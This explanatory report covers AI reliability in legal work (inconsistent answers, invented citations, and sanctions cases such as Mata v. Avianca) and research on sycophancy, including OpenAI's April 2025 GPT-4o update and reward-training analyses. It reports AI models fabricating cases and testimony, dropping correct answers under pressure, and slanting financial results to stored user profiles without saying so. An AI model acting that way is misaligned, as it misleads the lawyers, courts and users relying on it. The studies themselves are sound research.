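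Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also write that most lawyers, judges and clerks who use these tools assume the output will be the same every time. Office software creates the same expectation, but Blair-Stanek and Van Durme cite no survey of the profession to support their claim.

Companies have since replaced all four models, and newer ones can be very consistent when the law gives a clear answer. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The court had to decide whether a car accident fell under the law of Kansas, which capped damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, or that of Nebraska, which had no cap. GPT-5 was given both sides' arguments and all the cited legal texts, and it decided each of eight versions of the case 25 times. It gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, while the judges did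 so 52% of the time.

GPT-5 ran at a temperature of 1, so it was still sampling its answers. Sampling produces different verdicts only when more than one is reasonably likely, and here the probability of the correct verdict must have been close to 1.

The comparison with the judges is harder to interpret. "Correct" meant the outcome that the original experiment's designers had built into it, and in half of the versions the law was a flexible standard that may have left room for a different choice. The judges also seem to have disliked the cap. They applied it in 31% of cases, when the law as the designers understood it required it in 46%. Posner and Saran point out that some legal scholars regard such departures as part of a judge's job. Still, under the experiment's definition, a judge who overruled GPT-5 would have been wrong every time, which would count as under-reliance.

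Current models differ in how consistently they answer ordinary contract questions. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 30 contracts and paired each with one statement, such as "The recipient may copy confidential information." The model had to determine whether the contract supported the statement, contradicted it or didn't mention it. They sent each request 12 times in identical form and another 12 times in varied forms, such as with other questions about the same contract visible, or with the question first or last in a list.

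| Model | Same answer to 12 identical requests | Right answer to all 12 | Same answer to 12 varied requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 22 of 30 |

A lawyer who asks an AI a question several times can expose an uncertain answer, but will miss errors that the model makes consistently. Gemini never changed its answer to an identical request, yet for five of the 30 contracts it gave the same wrong answer 12 times. Zhang and colleagues tried varied requests on another 93 contracts, and 86% to 92% of the answers that never changed were right, depending on the model.

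Some of those errors are systematic. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tested models on cases that fell under either the current version of a statute or an older one. The nine models in its main comparison were right more than 70% of the time under the current version but less than 25% of the time under the older one. The newer GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families also did worse on the older law. A lawyer whose client signed a contract before the statute changed could ask repeatedly and get the wrong rule each time.

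Models also vary between runs when they extract information from a document. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) had a model list the legal issues in 50 court judgments twice, at a temperature of 0 and with a fixed random seed. The two runs scored 78.3% on a measure of overlap where 100% means identical lists. The model's overlap with a human expert was about the same, so much of the apparent disagreement between model and expert came from the model's own variation between runs.

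None of these newer tests repeats the 2025 experiment on the same hard questions, so they cannot show how much that kind of instability has fallen. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) comes closest, using 15 cases that had divided appeal judges in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, five of them from the 2025 dataset. Twenty model set-ups acted as judges, and other models of varying skill wrote arguments for randomly assigned sides. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and more than 90% of the time, depending on the judge, compared with the 50% expected if arguments made no difference. With the large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as judges, the range was about 66% to 79%.

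Judges should respond to good arguments, so some of this is desirable. But a lawyer who asks a chatbot about a case usually knows one side best and may describe the case in the client's terms. If the quality of the argument can change the verdict this much, an encouraging answer may partly reflect the lawyer's own advocacy.

### Why a model can invent a case

Legal citations follow a strict pattern. *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known decision about invented citations, is cited as 678 F. Supp. 3d 443, which means page 443 of volume 678 in the third series of the Federal Supplement, a collection of US court decisions. Language models are trained on so many citations that they can produce this pattern almost without fault. In a brief about an injured airline passenger, a likely continuation is a surname, "v.", the name of an airline, and a volume and page number in the usual range.

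A model writing on its own does not look up the volume. If a case is famous, its name and number have appeared together many times in the training text, so the right digits have a high probability. For an obscure case, or one that doesn't exist, many digits are about equally plausible, but the model still produces some, and the result looks like any other citation. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't prevent this, because the most probable page number can also be wrong.

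Invented cases can also be unusually persuasive, because a model often writes a decision that fits the lawyer's argument exactly. Real precedents tend to have awkward facts or to support only half of the argument.

A model could avoid many of these errors by answering that it doesn't know of a suitable case. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual training and testing discourage this. They compare models to students taking a hard exam. If a correct answer earns one point while a wrong answer and a blank both earn nothing, a student should always guess.

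The same arithmetic applies to citations. If a model has a 20% chance of getting a citation right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average under this scoring, and admitting ignorance earns none. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would earn 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, and the model would do better to abstain unless it was more than 50% sure. Kalai and colleagues therefore want developers to change the scoring of the main existing tests. They think adding a few separate tests for invented facts would not be enough while the well-known rankings still reward guesses. Training on users' approval, which a later section covers, may also push models towards confident answers.

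### What search and source links change

Legal publishers try to solve the problem by connecting the model to a database. The system first searches for relevant decisions, then adds passages from them to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from that text. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Because the correct citation is now in the prompt, the model is much more likely to reproduce it. The answer can also link to each decision.

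The search may still return a case from the wrong jurisdiction or one that a higher court has overturned, and the model may misdescribe what a real case decided. These errors are harder to notice than an invented case because the link works and the decision exists. A link helps only if the reader opens it and reads the decision. Doctors face a similar choice about whether to check the sources displayed with an answer, as a later section describes.

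*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and Stanford colleagues, 2024) reports the first preregistered test of AI legal research tools. Publishers had advertised that their products avoided hallucinations, and LexisNexis had guaranteed "hallucination-free" citations. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if its source did not support it, so the term covers more than invented cases. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than the general chatbot GPT-4. The study appeared in a journal in 2025, but its figures describe the products of 2024 and may not match the error rates of current tools.

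Later court records show that the problem persists. In April 2026 a federal appeals court dealt with a lawyer who admitted using CoCounsel, a legal research product from Thomson Reuters. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the court warned that even tools from trusted legal publishers can make errors.

General search engines have the same weakness. In the autumn of 2026 a senior prosecutor in England cited a precedent that did not exist. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that the reference came from an AI response shown during an internet search, and that two High Court judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". People may not think of such an answer as coming from a chatbot, because it appears where they are used to finding real documents.

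### From the first sanctions to withdrawn court rulings

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes *Mata v. Avianca* as the first high-profile case of a lawyer relying on invented authorities. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database of court decisions, gives the details. A passenger had sued the airline over an injury, and the airline asked the court to dismiss the claim. The passenger's lawyers had limited access to federal cases through their research subscription, so they used ChatGPT to find precedents. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, complete with quotations.

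The lawyer who had done the research told the court that he had not thought ChatGPT could make up cases. He had taken it for a kind of search engine, which can return an irrelevant case but doesn't normally invent one. When he asked whether *Varghese* was a real case, the chatbot said it was. This commission error came from a false belief about what kind of machine he was using.

When the airline's lawyers and the court could not find the decisions, the passenger's two lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a false opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith because of how they behaved after others had raised the problem, so the penalty is a poor measure of how much they had initially trusted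 the chatbot.

*Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in California, shows how such an error can pass from one experienced lawyer to another. Michael Wilner, the special master handling the parties' arguments about evidence, described what happened in a May 2025 order. One of the customer's lawyers used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini to prepare an outline for a brief. He sent it to colleagues at a second firm, who wrote the brief from it. They did not know that AI had produced the research, and they did not ask. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

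Wilner asked about two citations he could not find. The lawyers filed a new version without them, but it still had several other errors. He then demanded sworn explanations, struck the briefs, denied the request they supported and ordered the two firms to pay about $31,000. He wrote that the brief had at first persuaded him. He had looked up the cases to learn more, and had nearly relied on them in a ruling.

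Automation bias may apply to the lawyer who prepared the outline, but not to his colleagues at the second firm. They thought they were relying on another lawyer's work, so a belief that machines are objective can't explain why they didn't check it. When AI text enters a shared document without a label, people trust it as much as they trust the colleague who sent it.

Knowing about the risk does not reliably prevent the error. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had an AI policy and had trained over 200 people. His brief cited real cases but included quotations that did not appear in them. When he learned of this, he filed a correction that only removed the quotation marks, so the brief still misdescribed what the cases had decided. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself and did not penalise the firm.

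A federal court in Oregon dealt with a similar correction in December 2025, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The lawyers had deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law the cases were supposed to support, and according to Vaquill the court called this a coverup. Penalties and legal fees came to more than $110,000. In both cases the lawyers removed the visible error but kept the conclusion that rested on it, so a count of false citations would not capture all of their reliance on the AI.

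Chatbots also invent facts. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over an appeal against a murder conviction after ChatGPT made up police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. An invented precedent is fairly easy to expose because anyone with access to a law library can search for it, but to find invented testimony, someone has to compare the brief with the trial record.

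Judges' offices have made the same mistake. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, such as misquoted decisions and references to the wrong people. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley released that October, the judges explained that an intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT for research, against office rules, and a clerk in Wingate's had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help with a draft. Both wrote that the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

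These incidents are more serious than a faulty brief, because a ruling takes effect at once, while a brief has an opponent who wants to find its mistakes. They are weak evidence that the judges themselves trusted AI too much. The judges said they had not known their staff were using it, and the review that should have caught any bad draft failed.

### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, maintains the database that most reports on the subject cite. It had 206 cases in July 2025, according to MPR News (2025), and 1,455 on 17 May 2026. The latest count Vaquill reports, from 10 October 2026, is 2,184 cases, including 1,492 in the United States.

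Most of these people were not lawyers. Vaquill counted 885 American entries in which the person at fault had no lawyer and 587 that involved one. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The pattern is similar in Britain, where Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally assigned 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents to people and companies representing themselves and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee, a barrister, had expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now.

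An entry in Charlotin's database also doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was punished. He includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. Some ended with a warning. Of the 587 American entries with lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction. Among those with a sum of money, the median was $3,000. In one severe case, a federal judge in New York ended the case because of a lawyer's false citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, as Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports.

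The database is of little use for comparing products. Of the American entries involving lawyers, 466 list the tool as "implied" or "unidentified". Where courts did name a tool, they named ChatGPT most often, but it is also the most widely used chatbot, so it would probably appear most often even if it made errors less often than its rivals.

More importantly, nobody knows how many court documents lawyers have written with the help of AI, so the count can't be turned into a rate. If American lawyers had filed a million of them, 587 cases would be about 0.06%, and if they had filed 10,000, it would be nearly 6%. At the lower rate, lawyers would seem to check their work quite well, while the higher rate would be a sign of a serious problem in the profession. Charlotin suspects that there are many more cases than he has found, which would raise either rate. Most legal work never reaches a judge,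 and an invented case in an internal memo or a letter to a client may never be discovered.

The rise over time is ambiguous for the same reason. More lawyers are using AI, which could produce more cases even if each lawyer became more careful. Opponents and judges also know what to look for now, and some have software that checks citations automatically, so the count could rise even if the problem stayed the same or shrank.

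No one can calculate lawyers' relative self-reliance from these cases either. The database leaves out every lawyer who looked up a false citation and deleted it, and every case where the AI was right. It also doesn't record what the lawyers would have argued on their own. Some had a sound case from the start and used AI only to find support for it. In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Charlotin says lawyers sometimes win despite the invented citations, "because they were right on the merits".

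Over-reliance is only one possible reason for a false citation. A lawyer may believe that the chatbot doesn't make things up, as in *Mata*. Another may know that it does but run out of time. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a local lawyer told the court that he had received the brief at the last minute. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but fined only the other two. A third kind of lawyer never checked citations carefully, but wasn't caught when they came from a junior colleague or an old brief.

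All three file the same document, and the database records them the same way. A firm that wants to prevent another case needs to know which kind of lawyer it employs. An explanation of how language models write could help the first lawyer, but the second needs more time, and the third needs someone else to check the citations before the brief goes out.

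## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 and training on user approval

The invented citations in lawyers' briefs came from the way a language model chooses its words. Other errors come from preference training, a later stage in which a company trains the model to give answers that people rate highly. This usually improves the answers, but it can also teach a model to agree with whoever is asking. In a severe case in April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, far more flattering than before. The company withdrew the update within days and published two explanations.

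### The release and the rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

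About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it. An employee who asked about a business plan that weekend could therefore have received a much more favorable assessment than a week earlier without knowing why.

OpenAI published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. It explained that it had been trying to make the model's default personality more intuitive, and that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed three days later with more about the training. The update had combined several changes, including new ways of using people's feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer.

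Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also thought the thumbs data probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data.

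Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations of skills and behaviour, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, yet none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured it. The company released the update on the strength of the good results, despite a few testers' unease.

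The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and how much people used the model. A model that training has made too eager to please will tend to do well on these measures. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to hold back a model that behaves badly even if users rate it highly.

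### How ratings change a model

Preference training starts from a model that can already write competent answers. In the standard method, raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and they do this many thousands of times on many prompts.

Developers then train a second system, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives every answer a score r, and the difference between two scores determines how likely raters are to prefer one answer to the other:

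P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Raters are expected to choose answers A and B 50% of the time each if their scores are equal, and to choose A about 73% of the time if it scores one point more than B.

In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model is only an approximation of what people want, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a well-known result about where this process ends if it works perfectly:

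p(y) is proportional to p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / b)

Here p₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, p(y) is its probability after training, and b is the strength of the penalty. A small b lets the model move further towards high-scoring answers. The formula closely resembles the one for choosing the next token, with b in place of the temperature and whole answers in place of tokens.

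Suppose a manager asks whether her reorganisation plan is sound, and the model can either praise the plan or point out its main flaw. Raters prefer the praise 60% of the time, so the gap between the two scores is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. If both answers were equally likely before training and b is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of praise by exp(0.405 / 0.1) = 1.5^10, or about 58. The probability of praise is then 58/59, or about 98%, even though 40% of raters preferred the answer that pointed out the flaw.

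The outcome depends heavily on b. With b at 1, the model gives the agreeable answer 60% of the time, exactly matching the raters. This rises to 69% with b at 0.5 and 88% with b at 0.2. The outcome also depends on how often the original model gave the agreeable answer. If it did so only 1% of the time, training with b at 0.1 would raise that to about 37%. Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect almost disappears when the starting model is nearly certain of its answer, so answers about well-known facts are less affected than debatable judgements about a plan.

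The example assumes that there are only two answers, which differ only in whether they agree with the manager. It also assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly from unlimited data, and that training finds the exact optimum, which real training only approximates. Thumbs-up ratings are also not paired comparisons, and OpenAI did not explain in either account how it converted them into a reward or how much weight they had.

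Most importantly, the example has only one source of reward, while OpenAI uses several. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written rules, and whether users like it. Suppose a separate signal for correctness gives the critical answer an advantage of 0.5. That outweighs the 0.41 for agreement, so the model praises the plan only 28% of the time. If other changes then reduce the weight of the correctness signal by 30%, the advantage falls to 0.35 and the model praises the plan 64% of the time. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how OpenAI's explanation could work. A moderate change in the balance between signals can reverse the usual answer, even if no one intended to reward flattery.

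Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. They took factual questions and either added a wrong suggestion from the user or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, when the researchers generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the result became more sycophantic as the number of answers increased. On the other prompts, the same procedure made the results less sycophantic. Optimising for reward therefore strengthens whichever tendency the reward model already scores higher on that kind of question.

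They also derive a correction that subtracts points from answers that agree with a false claim. In the manager example, subtracting 0.41 points from the agreeable answer would bring it back to 50%. But the training software must reliably detect agreement, which is hard because people often only hint at what they believe. Shapira and colleagues proved that their correction is the smallest that works, but they have not yet trained a model with it.

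### What raters prefer

Early evidence that raters reward agreement comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a study led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers first showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic in ordinary tasks. The assistants gave warmer feedback on an argument when the user said they liked it. They often abandoned correct answers when a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and one model, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

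To look for a cause, the researchers examined 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset Anthropic had used in training. Crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer in each pair. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's own views, and then used a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these features. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. However, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%, and the crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers.

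Optimisation can amplify a small preference. If raters chose the agreeable answer 56% of the time, then under the simple model above, with b at 0.1, training would lead to that answer 92% of the time. In practice, Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 by this method, and others did not. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when this stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

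Another test used 266 common misconceptions to compare answers that corrected the user with polished answers that agreed. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the polished agreement above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreement still scored higher in 45% of cases. Crowdworkers also became less reliable on harder topics, even though the misconceptions they judged were not their own. They had no internet access, so some may have believed the better-written answer. More ratings from people who cannot tell which answer is right would not solve this problem.

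Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, re-examined the explanation at Meta using three large collections of human ratings of paired answers. They point out that agreeing with users who are right is good service, so they had an AI grader assess whether each user's claim was valid. The two answers were equally agreeable in most pairs in two of the collections and in about 40% of pairs in the third. Otherwise, raters picked the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in two collections and about 52% in the third. This preference was often strongest when the user was right.

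The results for wrong claims about morals and relationships varied widely between datasets. In Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on answers to their own prompts, users preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by a margin of 23 percentage points. The margin was 3 points in Anthropic's dataset, where crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves. In a third dataset, annotators in five countries preferred the less agreeable answer slightly more often.

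This order fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that ratings favour agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt also does the rating. The support is weak, because the three collections differ in other ways. But if the conjecture is right, it applies to ChatGPT's thumbs-up button, because people who press it are usually rating answers to their own questions.

Replacing human raters would not necessarily remove the problem. Developers increasingly have another AI system grade answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write criteria for 20 desirable qualities without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for "supportiveness" rewarded answers that "validate their views", and those for "social harmony" rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user was factually wrong. A small model trained on these criteria agreed inappropriately with users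 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for versions trained on the opposite qualities. The researchers had chosen these 20 qualities because they seemed likely to increase inappropriate agreement. Another 20 qualities, chosen at random, raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

### Accurate answers and satisfied users

More recent experiments suggest that the conflict between accuracy and approval has persisted since OpenAI's update. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), a Duke University study, used one model, GPT-5.4-mini, with four sets of instructions. The "objective" version had to judge claims on their merits, remain respectful, and change its answer only if the user gave a good reason. Two other versions were mildly and strongly sycophantic, and the baseline had no instructions about its personality.

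| Version | Right answers to general knowledge questions | Right answers after repeated challenges | Told both sides of a quarrel that they were not at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The first two columns come from different sets of questions. The versions had about the same amount of knowledge, but they differed greatly in how often they kept an answer when a user repeatedly argued for a wrong one. The last column covers 1,591 quarrels that the researchers presented from both sides, a comparison that participants in Cheng and colleagues' advice experiments could not make.

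The baseline's feedback also became more positive when a user said "I really like" a poem, argument or piece of mathematics, in 94.7% of the comparisons that showed a difference. The figure was 65.2% for the version told to be objective, so the instruction reduced the favouritism but did not remove it.

Each of two hundred people then discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, the objective version scored 0.78 points lower than the baseline for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust, after adjustment for other differences. The two sycophantic versions also scored higher than the objective one for respect and satisfaction. A company that chose between the baseline and the objective version by these ratings would pick the baseline, even though it gave up far more of its correct answers under pressure.

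Users did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the baseline. They changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of the discussions, and this rate did not differ significantly between versions. Users of the objective version were more likely than users of the baseline to lose some confidence in their opinion (13.9% of discussions against 3.6%), but this difference was less certain after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested.

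In a second experiment, 198 people wrote two emails, such as a complaint to a shop about the wrong headphones, and revised them with the AI's feedback. Those who used the objective version added 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those who used the mildly sycophantic one. An AI grader rated the final emails equally good. Many adults can probably write such a complaint without expert criticism, so a harder writing task might have shown a difference in quality.

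Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. Participants in the user experiments did not rate answers known to be right or wrong, so the results do not show that people prefer false answers. The instructions also changed both the tone of the answers and how much they agreed with users. Users may have disliked the objective version's tone but may have accepted the same disagreement in warmer words.

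### Financial questions and a number puzzle

People at work often ask questions that have a definite answer, which should leave less room for flattery. Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Agreement*, tested this for Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses. They gave eight models questions about companies' financial documents and put pressure on them in three ways. A user might simply reject the model's answer and ask it to try again, or reject it and propose a different one. In the third case, the model received information about the user's beliefs, preferences and past behaviour that the researchers had written to conflict with the correct answer. Four of the models had these scores on one of the two tests, FinanceBench:

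| Model | Right answers without pressure | After the user rejected the answer | After the user proposed another answer | With a conflicting user profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 91% | 87% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 69% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 71% | 24% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 79% | 72% | 66% | 32% |

Simple objections did little to lower accuracy overall. The main exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which fell from 87% to 45% when the user proposed another answer. GPT-5.2 improved after users rejected its answers. The researchers had users object to every answer, right or wrong, so models also had a chance to correct their mistakes. Stable overall accuracy can therefore hide cases where a model abandoned a right answer, just as a professional's overall accuracy can hide over-reliance.

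Profiles did much more harm. Adding neutral information lowered GPT-5.2's score only to 83%, so prompt length was not the main reason. GPT-5.2 still got 79% right when it received the profile through a memory tool instead of the prompt. Users would have had trouble noticing the problem, since GPT-5.2 did not mention the profile's influence in 76% of the wrong answers it gave with the profile in the prompt. An analyst who has told her assistant that she considers a company undervalued might later receive a calculation that supports her view, with no sign that her opinion influenced it.

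Zhao and colleagues designed the profiles to mislead, so the scores measure how far the models can be misled, not how often this happens at work. Some of the errors may also not be sycophancy, because a model may have read a user's stated preference as an instruction. On the second test, where models had to find the documents themselves, a conflicting profile lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67% to 52% but made no real difference to Claude Opus 4.5's.

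The Meta study supports the general finding with a broader set of questions. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user directly before a question aimed at that user's views, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average. It rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile had little effect. These users were also invented, but the result is a reason to be cautious about assistants that remember their users. Colleagues who ask the same question from their own accounts may each get an answer that fits what they already think.

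A model can also mislead people without stating anything false. Princeton researchers Batista and Griffiths (2026) showed this with a classic puzzle in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Their 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. In each of three rounds, participants proposed a rule and rated how likely it was to be right. After each of the first two rounds, an AI gave them another sequence. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two.

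An AI might offer 8-10-12 as an example of this guess. The sequence fits both the guess and the real rule, so it cannot expose the mistake. Suppose ten sequences fit the guessed rule and 1,000 fit the real one. To someone who believes the examples are random, 8-10-12 is 100 times as likely under the guessed rule, which seems like strong evidence for it. But the AI chose the sequence because the person had already named that rule, so the example is not evidence for it. Batista and Griffiths proved that people who reason perfectly but do not realise this will become surer of their guesses and, on average, get no closer to the truth.

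In the experiment, 5.9% of those who used GPT-5.1 with its normal behaviour found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those whose AI took its examples from a random list of even numbers. Confidence rose by 5 points on a 100-point scale in the first group and fell by 57 in the second. The fall was more reasonable, since most people in both groups were wrong. When the researchers told the AI to pick examples that fitted the participant's guess, the results were about the same as with normal GPT-5.1.

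The AI's choice of examples seems to have mattered more than flattery. When the AI had instructions to praise people enthusiastically, 11.8% found the rule, about twice as many as with the normal version. Approval training is only one possible explanation for the choice of examples. GPT-5.1 may have taken a participant's guess as a request for examples of it. The puzzle took a few minutes and had no consequences, and more people dropped out of the random group than any other group, so the size of the effect may not carry over to work. The same thing could still happen to a manager who asks for examples of companies that succeeded with her strategy, because even if every example is real, she won't hear about the companies that failed with it.

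### Different kinds of flattery

These experiments use the word sycophancy for different behaviours, which makes models hard to compare. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. About 94% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. Most thought that slanting the facts toward a user's opinion was sycophantic, but they were divided about a gentle tone or softened criticism. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on a test of whether models give in to objections, but as the least sycophantic on a test of how models treat users in personal matters. A buyer who reads that a model has low sycophancy needs to know which test the developer used.

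LaMontagne explains in *AI Sycophancy* that Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology distinguish numerical sycophancy, where the AI moves its answer away from the facts and towards the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, which consists of flattery, reassurance and tone. They think verbal sycophancy may even be useful. They suggest that a new employee with little confidence might benefit from encouragement, while an experienced manager might trust a blunter tool more.

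The argument is plausible, because a friendly tone could make someone more willing to accept a valid correction and so raise their relative AI reliance. Numerical sycophancy can't help in this way, because it removes the correction. The argument is still a hypothesis, since the MIT group is running its experiment and has published no results. A person who enjoys the praise may also check the AI's answers less.

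Some users test their chatbots themselves. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected discussions from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a startup deliberately proposed weak ideas and reported that it supported them all. Others asked the same question in different ways or compared several chatbots. People who complain on a forum are not typical users, and testing a chatbot with weak ideas requires enough knowledge to recognise them. Beginners, who need criticism most, are less able to notice when it is missing.

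### The developers' written rules

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version included the rules "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't be sycophantic". OpenAI released the flattering update about two months later.

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. A user may ask for a one-sided speech, but the model should not change the facts it reports because it has guessed what the user would like. Its tone, however, can adapt to hints. By this standard, a stored profile should not affect a financial calculation, but it did when Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.2. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document and that training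 can accidentally teach them to break it.

Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. It asks Claude to give honest opinions instead of telling people what they want to hear, to avoid flattery, and not to encourage dependence that isn't in the person's real interest. Claude should normally be even-handed on contested political questions, but should not pretend the evidence is balanced when it isn't. The two companies' documents differ mainly in form. OpenAI ranks its rules by who may override them, while Anthropic mostly explains the values behind its guidance and relies more on the model's judgement. Neither document is evidence of how the models behave.

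It is partly fair to describe chatbots as optimised for satisfaction. OpenAI trains for user approval, among other things, and in April 2025 that approval had too much influence. But the company also rewards correct answers, the crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' data favoured truthful ones, and the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested scored a correction above agreement on most prompts. A model trained only to please would not have kept 87% of its financial answers correct after users proposed different ones.

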